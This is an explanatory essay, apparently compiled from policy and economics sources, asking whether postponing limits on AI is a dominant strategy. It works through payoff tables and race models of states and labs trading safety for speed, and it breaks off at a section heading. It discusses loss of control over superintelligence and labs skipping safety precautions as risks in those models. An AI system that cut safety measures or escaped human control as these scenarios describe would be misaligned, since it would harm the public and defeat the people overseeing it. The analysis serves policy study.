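# Whether waiting to constrain AI is the dominant strategy, and how competition shortens the time left to act

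## What is being postponed, who is waiting, and what "dominant" means

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have argued over whether to limit the technology by law, by a pause in training new models or by international agreement. Many of those who could impose a limit say they would accept one if their rivals did, and then wait, because a country or company that restrains itself alone expects to fall behind. In the strongest version of this reasoning, waiting is a "dominant strategy", the best choice whatever the rival does. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. But waiting may be best only because the rival is waiting too, or it may be a mistake.

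*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, summarizes the argument against stopping as "If we stop and they don't, they win everything", and then disputes it. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump's version, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, is "whoever wins AI, wins". Some refusals to slow down don't rest on competition. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". His reason, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese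 Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, was that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry.

### Three decisions

The one-line argument covers at least three decisions, and the feared loss differs between them.

A developer may postpone a pause because rival developers could quickly gain from it. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that each week of holding back lets a competitor release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company agrees that a slowdown would be safer, she argues, "none of them wants to slow down first". She concludes that someone has to set rules for all of them at once.

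A government can postpone a law. A national law binds every company in the country, so no domestic competitor gains from it, and the fear is that foreign competitors will. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of his examples is a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have barred the states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Congress did not enact the ban. Abiri disputes that well-designed rules slow development much. The effect varies with the rule. For example, a duty to report accidents slows a developer less than a cap on computing power does.

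Two states can postpone an agreement. Under an agreement, neither has to act alone, at least on paper, but each fears the other will sign and then cheat. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The Free Press Journal later described the status of both as unclear.

One person can support some of these decisions and oppose others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed one step that the company would take alone (giving outside evaluators employee-level access), another for companies and governments in democratic countries, and a last one that also needs authoritarian governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable,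 but asked for slower development and legislation. Evidence that a developer would not benefit from pausing alone is therefore weak evidence against a law.

The word "delay" is also ambiguous, because writers use it both for holding back the technology and for putting off limits on it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that the KU Leuven essay quotes, uses it in the first sense when it objects that a moratorium would "delay innovation". So do *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses "delay" for a pause in development, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which uses it for withholding an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone may download. Postponement means that a government or company puts off a rule, a pause or some other restriction. Slowing, or pacing, means developing AI more slowly than one could. Companies can slow down by choice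 while their government postpones every rule, and a government can pass a reporting law without delay that slows nobody.

### Dominant strategies, best replies and equilibria

A strategy is dominant if it gives an actor a better result than any alternative, whatever the others choose. A best reply is the choice that gives an actor the best result against one particular choice by the others. A best reply to one choice can be a poor reply to another, so a strategy is dominant only if it is the best reply to all of them. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one.

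Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose once whether to constrain AI now or wait, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting is dominant:

| | B constrains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A constrains now | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A waits | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B constrains, A gets 3 by constraining and 4 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 0 by constraining and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by waiting, whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait and receive 1 each. Both would be better off if they both constrained and received 3 each.

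In the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other accepts it too:

| | B constrains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A constrains now | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by constraining if B constrains (4 against 3), but still does better by waiting if B waits (1 against 0). Neither choice is dominant, because each government's best reply is to copy the other. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both constrain and one where both wait, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will constrain with probability p, constraining is worth 4p on average and waiting is worth 3p + (1 − p), so constraining is better when p exceeds one half.

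With one more change, constraining becomes dominant:

| | B constrains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A constrains now | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If its rival constrains AI, A gets 4 by constraining and 3 by waiting. If the rival waits, A gets 2 by constraining and 1 by waiting. A government with these payoffs that waits for its rival is making a mistake. If A constrains alone, the rival overtakes it and gets 3 to A's 2, but A is still better off than if both had waited.

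Two comparisons distinguish the payoff tables. One is whether an actor would rather wait while its rival shows restraint than have both show restraint. An actor that would has a reason to exploit its rival's restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma; otherwise, the game is an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert, Swoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the state expects the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) to exceed the gain from supremacy.

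The other comparison is whether constraining alone is worse than waiting together, which depends on how much ground an actor loses. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes the common view that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or research methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates from one analyst are right, constraining alone has a higher payoff than the usual argument assumes, but restraint would be dominant only if that payoff also exceeded the payoff from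 waiting together.

Published race models disagree about which payoff table fits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman treat it as an assurance game because a race exposes both states to war and loss of control. The right table may also depend on the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is an assurance game.

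The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, trust and information can be enough. If inspectors can show each government that the other has constrained AI, both will want to do the same. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help, because a government that knows its rival has constrained AI can get 4 by waiting. The payoffs themselves have to change. Suppose an enforceable treaty takes 2 points from any government that waits. The payoff from waiting then falls from 4 to 2 against a rival that constrains, and from 1 to −1 against a rival that waits, so constraining is dominant. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction between commitment, which changes payoffs, and verification, which gives confidence without changing them. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. If they are right about that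 but wrong that governments are in an assurance game, the problem is much harder to fix.

An observer cannot tell from public statements which game a government is in. A government in the assurance game could truthfully say "We would accept limits if our rivals did", but so could one in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the limits are joint and enforceable, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to 1. The two behave differently only when a rival moves first. The two sides may also have different payoffs. If A has assurance payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B waits in any case and A's best reply is to wait as well, so both governments act the same way for different reasons. Suspicion can produce the same result even when their payoffs are the same. The experts whom Qi quotes see the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China, and a government that holds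 this view will not take a rival's call for restraint as a sign that the rival means to restrain itself.

### Best this year and best every year

Each table describes a single choice, but governments and companies face that choice repeatedly, which can change the best strategy even when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and that each constrains AI until the other waits, then waits in every later year. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Continued restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it brings 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Continued restraint is therefore at least as good whenever d is one third or more, even though waiting is still dominant in any single year taken alone.

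This works only if each side notices a breach in time and still has years left to respond. In a model of two competing AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*) find that the threat of racing later can sustain pacing now. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for longer, because a firm that stops pacing builds a larger lead before its rival responds.

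The payoffs also change over time. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that it makes sense in 2026 because researchers can learn much from current models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds the opposite trend for a period of rapid advance. In its main scenario, a month's pause is worth less the later it starts, and eventually does harm, because developers then spend longer with a model that is already dangerous. The paper adds that a later pause can be worth more if stronger models make safety research productive enough. So the best date for a pause depends on how fast researchers learn compared with how fast the danger grows.

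A run of sensible postponements can also end badly. Suppose a law costs 1 for each year in force and prevents a loss of 10 in year 4. Passing it in year 1 costs 4, in year 2 costs 3, and in year 3 costs 2, while never passing it costs 10. If year 3 is the last chance, waiting saves 1 in each of the first two years, but waiting a third time raises the cost from 2 to 10. If the last chance is equally likely to be year 2 or year 3, a plan to act in year 3 costs 6 on average (half of 2 plus half of 10), while acting in year 2 costs 3. The case for waiting to learn more, which economists call its option value, depends on still being able to act afterwards.

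### The window for intervention

The window for intervention is the period in which a limit on AI can still be adopted, be enforced and have its intended effect. It closes when any one of these becomes impossible. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the fullest list of ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and it includes an example of each failure.

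A society can fail to adopt constraints on AI because it has come to depend on the technology. If hospitals, banks and tax offices run on a few companies' models, a legislature that would once have restricted those models may no longer have a majority for doing so.

Enforcement can fail even if the law does not change. Barnett considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power, which requires governments to know where the specialised chips are. Smuggling, wide distribution and better training methods make that harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Two years later, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 11,000 at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 at the higher rate, and inspectors could not find every cluster as small as 30 chips.

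The effect can disappear even when enforcement is perfect, because a ban on training comes too late for a dangerous model that a developer has already trained. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to anyone else.

Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, social dependence as difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He also warns that nobody may recognise the point of no return at the time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "governance window", more narrowly to mean the period in which large developers' models are far ahead of those that everyone can run. The paper suggests that a safe organisation could gain time for safety research by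 investing heavily and early, so an increase in speed does not necessarily shorten the time available.

Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether a developer considering a pause, a government considering a law, or a pair of states considering an agreement is better off waiting whatever the rival does, only if the rival waits, or never. The second is how long each of them will still be able to adopt an enforceable, effective limit, given how competition affects that time.

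## One-shot models: when racing is the best reply to every choice of the rival

In a one-shot model, each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, so neither can wait for the other to move first or punish it afterwards. Most of these models concern slowing or pausing AI development, not passing laws about it, so racing in them means postponing a pause.

### How much safety a team gives up to win

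*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

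A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner.

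Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now less safe. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster therefore rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

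Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because it helps a team judge when a risk is worth taking. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team limits how cautious it can be. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

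Both patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. Extra teams reduce the danger when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because the teams are less likely to all be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Recklessness is not a dominant strategy in this model. A team that drops every precaution and wins is certain to cause a disaster, so it does better with some caution, whatever its rivals do. But the model omits the option to stop the race and any harm from a disaster beyond the loss of the prize, both of which matter for a pause.

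### When racing is dominant for a state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds the option of pausing and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses a race without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing when W = 1. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states and is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The last variable is technological uncertainty, σ.

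Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. They base the 15% on surveys of researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that severe. These forecasts concern advanced AI in general, so the 15-point difference between racing and pausing is an assumption.

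When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of winning, plus its chance of losing times the value of losing. Winning is worth 1 to a state that paused and 0.85 − 0.15C to one that raced. Losing is worth 1 − W if the rival paused and 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C if the rival raced.

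Two thresholds for each state follow from these payoffs. Let q be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Against a rival that pauses, it should pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

Against a rival that races, it should still pause if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Racing is the best reply to both of the rival's choices, and therefore dominant, only when C lies below both thresholds. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The table below shows state A's expected payoff at three values of C.

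| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At C = 4, the game is an assurance game, because A does better by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races. At C = 10, pausing is dominant, although it is only slightly better than racing if B races.

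The second threshold is so much higher because a state that is level with its rival gains little by pausing alone. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, since the racing rival will probably win.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, C is low and both states race. Trust is the assurance game. In Safe Harmony, C is high enough that both pause. Subversion requires unequal states, and in it the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

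Suppose the frontrunner leads by Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, with the other values unchanged. C is above both of the frontrunner's thresholds (−0.38 and 1.35), so pausing is its dominant strategy. C is below both of the laggard's (3.56 and 16.38), so racing is the laggard's dominant strategy. Racing against a paused frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner accepts this because its own pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%. If C rises to 4, pausing is still dominant for the frontrunner, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. A frontrunner that would pause even alone can therefore bring about a joint pause, but only if the laggard fears losing control enough.

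The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one value from the case of two equal states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk.

| Change | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C ≥ 0.76 | C ≥ 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C ≥ 0.81 | C ≥ 5.91 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | C ≥ 2.93 | C ≥ 5.16 |

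If extinction counts as more than ten times as bad as victory is good, pausing is better even at the highest of these figures. But the model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that two states that both pause still build superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. A real moratorium could delay medical and economic benefits for years without making the eventual system safe.

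Each government also judges C for itself. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But polls don't measure how a government weighs catastrophe against supremacy, and a government gives up far less by founding a safety institute than by pausing.

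### Whether one side can reduce the danger alone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful result about restraint by one side in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

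If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in an assurance game.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so that the gain is 1.6. With c = 1, each country gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 6.6 and its rival gets 3.4. Accelerating is therefore better against either choice. With c = 3, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back, getting 6 instead of 4.6, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates, getting 3 instead of 1.4.

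Holding back is never dominant in this model, however large c becomes. A country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does, so it might as well try to win. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely whenever it has a chance of winning. The two models give different results for restraint by one side because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

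Abraham and colleagues note that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. With the numbers above, holding back would be the better reply to an accelerating rival if the second country's acceleration added more than 1.6 to the shared harm. That could happen if a country under pressure from a close rival skips more tests than it would with a large lead. It is less likely if one reckless project is enough to cause the whole disaster.

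Their report also has a version in which each country keeps to one pace and earns income each period until AGI arrives. With c = 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each period, joint restraint is stable if the baseline pace earns at least 0.07 more per period than accelerating alone. That margin is small, but it still requires the careful country to earn more than the fast one, and the fast one may well earn more in a market that rewards the newest model.

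### The number of competitors

Companies face a similar trade-off when they divide money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

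Dziuda argues in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm may as well try to win while others race, because a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it had taken part. Suppose that a successful AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth −12 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), and watching a rival win is worth −20. A firm that expects a rival to build AGI therefore prefers to build it first, but it would most prefer that nobody build it.

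With these numbers, racing is a best reply to racing, but it isn't dominant, because a firm whose rivals had all stopped would do better to stop too, for a payoff of 0. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual defence of racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". That defence assumes the rival will build it, so it doesn't show what a firm should do if its rival would stop.

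According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would exploit the commitment instead. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that lobbies for regulation while spending billions on development may therefore be sincere.

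Not every limit reduces the danger in this model, however. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how many firms compete. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can pursue both speed and safety. A cap on computing power would then delay AGI but could make it more dangerous if it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitment devices and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances.

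Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result on the number of competitors. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), players compete for a prize by choosing how far to take a dangerous activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. Danger requires at least two competitors, but each further competitor makes the players less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, so "more rivals, more danger" is a common result of race models but not a general law. Breaking up or merging AI companies could therefore help or harm, depending on how each firm responds to having more rivals.

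### When a limit on unsafe development helps

Even where unsafe development is dominant, a limit on it doesn't always help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which development teams copy whichever behaviour earns more. Teams race in pairs over many rounds for a large final prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed v, but with probability p they suffer a setback that destroys everything they have earned.

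If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Payoffs per round can then be measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs. Two safe teams get 1/2 each. An unsafe team gets v(1 − p) against a safe team, which gets almost nothing. Two unsafe teams get v(1 − p)/2 each.

If p is greater than 1 − 1/v, everyone is better off when all teams are safe. But teams copy more successful behaviour, and safe behaviour is more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only if it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3v). When skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster (v = 1.5), the two thresholds for p are 33% and 78%.

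| Chance of a setback | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Blocks useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Makes the teams better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the middle region, where the behaviour that spreads is not what is best for the group. Where the risk is lower, a ban on unsafe work would leave the teams worse off, and where it is higher, they have enough reason to be careful without a rule.

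The middle region contains two different games. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe team gets v(1 − p) and a safe team gets one half. With v = 1.5, being unsafe is better against either kind of opponent as long as p is below 67%, so between 33% and 67% the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78% they are in an assurance game, where a team would choose to be safe if it were sure its opponent would be, but unsafe behaviour still tends to spread.

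More competing teams widen the middle region, and in a short race the high-risk region disappears because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. In a long race, income along the way outweighs the distant prize, so safe behaviour spreads even in some cases where taking risks would make the teams better off. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage speed in those cases.

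There is a real argument for some postponement, because a government that cannot tell how risky a technology is, or whether the race will be short, may do harm by imposing a rule too early. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it in the middle region but suppresses useful innovation in the low-risk one. He prefers voluntary but binding commitments, with penalties only for teams that join and then break their word. In his model, these reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle region without over-regulating the low-risk one.

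But the argument depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure only the welfare of the competing teams. With v = 1.5, a 30% chance of losing everything counts as acceptable, because 0.7 × 1.5 is more than 1. They also tested setbacks that spread to the other teams, and found the same boundaries for a short race. Their measure excludes customers and citizens who would suffer from an accident without sharing in the prize. Including them would lower the risk at which regulation begins to help. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, and weak for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

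### Whether winning is decisive

In all of these models, states race because winning is worth much more than losing, and the result changes if it isn't. For two equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, with σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk, racing is not dominant at any positive C if W is below 0.39. In the RAND model, there is no incentive to race if A equals B. If the second country does better than the first because it can copy the technology without paying to invent it, B exceeds A and holding back is dominant.

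Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the best-known case for an American race to AGI, predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. They also argue that advocates of racing underestimate its dangers, which include greater nuclear instability and a lower chance that AI safety research succeeds. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of what racing promises at much lower risk.

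A race is decisive only if the lead lasts long enough for the winner to use it. ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at six to seven months, so the United States would have roughly that long to turn better AI into military or economic control, against a rival with nuclear weapons. It could succeed if AI sharply accelerated its own improvement and the gap widened. If progress remained gradual, the loser would probably catch up before the winner could do much with its lead.

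Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, the race for it is extremely dangerous, because a state about to lose has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the winner first. The winner might also lose control of what it has built. So the size of the advantage, which is supposed to justify racing, also makes racing more dangerous.

Their conclusion that this produces an assurance game depends on when the danger arises and how large it is. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint was worth 3, racing alone 4, a joint race 1 and restraint alone 0. If the risk of war lowers only the value of a joint race, from 1 to −1, the result is a game of chicken, in which each side would hold back if its rival raced and race if its rival held back. If the value of racing alone also fell below 3, restraint would be dominant. In an assurance game, racing alone is worth less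 than joint restraint, but a joint race is still worth more than restraint alone, as when racing alone is worth 2 and a joint race 0.5. The value of racing alone could fall because a lone racer might lose control of its AI, or be attacked by a state that had stopped its own programme but feared the result of the racer's.

The two objections partly conflict. If the advantage is modest, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, a losing state has less reason to risk war over it. Still, an advocate of racing has to answer one objection or the other. Racing looks best when the advantage is large enough to matter but too small to provoke an attack.

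Another reply is that even if winning is not decisive, this makes little difference, because governments act on what they believe. *To Regulate or Not*, the published version of the paper by Han and colleagues, invokes the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief people act on has real consequences even if it is false. The belief that there is a race can therefore create one.

Under the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues, one government's belief that the winner takes everything can be enough to make both governments race, even if the belief is wrong and the other government knows it. Suppose two equal states both have σ = 0.1, a 15% risk and C = 1, but estimate the winner's advantage, W, differently. State B believes that the winner takes everything (W = 1), which puts its lower threshold at 1.59. Its C is below that, so racing is dominant for it. State A believes that the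 loser keeps most of the benefits (W = 0.3). A would pause if B did, but it should pause against a racing rival only if C is at least 1.96, so it races too.

This reply explains why governments race, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Persuasion would need to change B's mind, because A already believes that winning is not decisive. If B came to share A's estimate, racing would no longer be dominant for either state, and each would do best to pause if it expected the other to pause.

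## Timing models: waiting for the rival to stop first

In timing models, each company chooses when to act, so a company that wants a joint pause can wait for its rival to stop first. Like most one-shot models, they cover a company's own decision to stop, slow down or hold back a release, not laws.

### Preemption and attrition

In a preemption game, each player gains by moving before the other. Suppose two firms are developing a product, and only the first to launch earns anything. The product is worth 10 after five years of testing, and 2 less for each year of testing skipped. A firm that expects its rival to launch in year 5 does better to launch just before and earn almost 10. The rival then has a reason to launch earlier still, and this continues until neither firm does any testing and the product is worth nothing.

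In a war of attrition, each side wants the other to give way first. Suppose two shops each lose 1 a month while they fight over a market worth 12 to the survivor. In the symmetric equilibrium, each quits at a rate of one twelfth per month, so the chance that its rival quits makes another month of fighting worth 1 on average, equal to its cost. The first shop quits after six months on average, and neither makes a net gain on average. With a smaller prize, they would give way sooner.

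An AI race combines two timing games. A company has a reason to move early, because releasing a more capable model first may win it customers and data that its rivals then cannot get. It also has a reason to stop late, because if it stops first, it falls behind for as long as its rival continues. It can therefore rush its releases while it waits for someone else to pause.

### When each firm sees the other stop

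At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms with these preferences find it hard to stop.

In this model, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. While either firm is still developing, the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens if it has not happened yet, depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is over and they go on earning from what they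 have built.

A firm whose rival has already stopped faces a simple comparison. Another month of development raises its profit in every later month, but it might lose everything. If the month adds 4% to profit and carries a 3% chance of disaster, the firm should go on. If the chance is 5%, it should stop. In general, with π for profit, t for the firm's own technology and λ for the hazard, it should stop once

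d(log π)/dt ≤ λ.

The ceiling is the date when this first holds for two firms that are level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm develops past the ceiling if each sees at once when the other stops. If both are still developing at the ceiling and firm A stops, firm B sees this and faces the comparison above, so B stops too. A can therefore end the race by stopping. It does so because the best it can hope for by continuing is that B falls behind, and even then the extra profit would not justify the risk.

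The argument extends to more than two firms, because the last firm still developing would stop, the second-to-last can count on that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

The ceiling can still be very dangerous. Suppose a year of a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 (α), and a year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.3 (β). The hazard starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year. Each firm stops when the hazard reaches α, which takes 2.3 years, and the chance of a disaster by then is 44%. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.2. That takes one year, and the chance of a disaster by then is 13%. They would stop earlier because the rival's progress cancels much of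 what each firm gains from its own.

These firms also care only about their own profits. A firm that counted the public's losses as well would stop sooner.

The result also requires the danger to end when development does. If a system remains dangerous after both firms have stopped, the condition for stopping becomes α ≤ λ′/(r + λ), where r is the firms' discount rate and λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. The firms then face the present hazard whether or not they stop, so only growth in the hazard restrains them, and a severe but constant hazard would never stop the race.

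### When a stop takes time to notice

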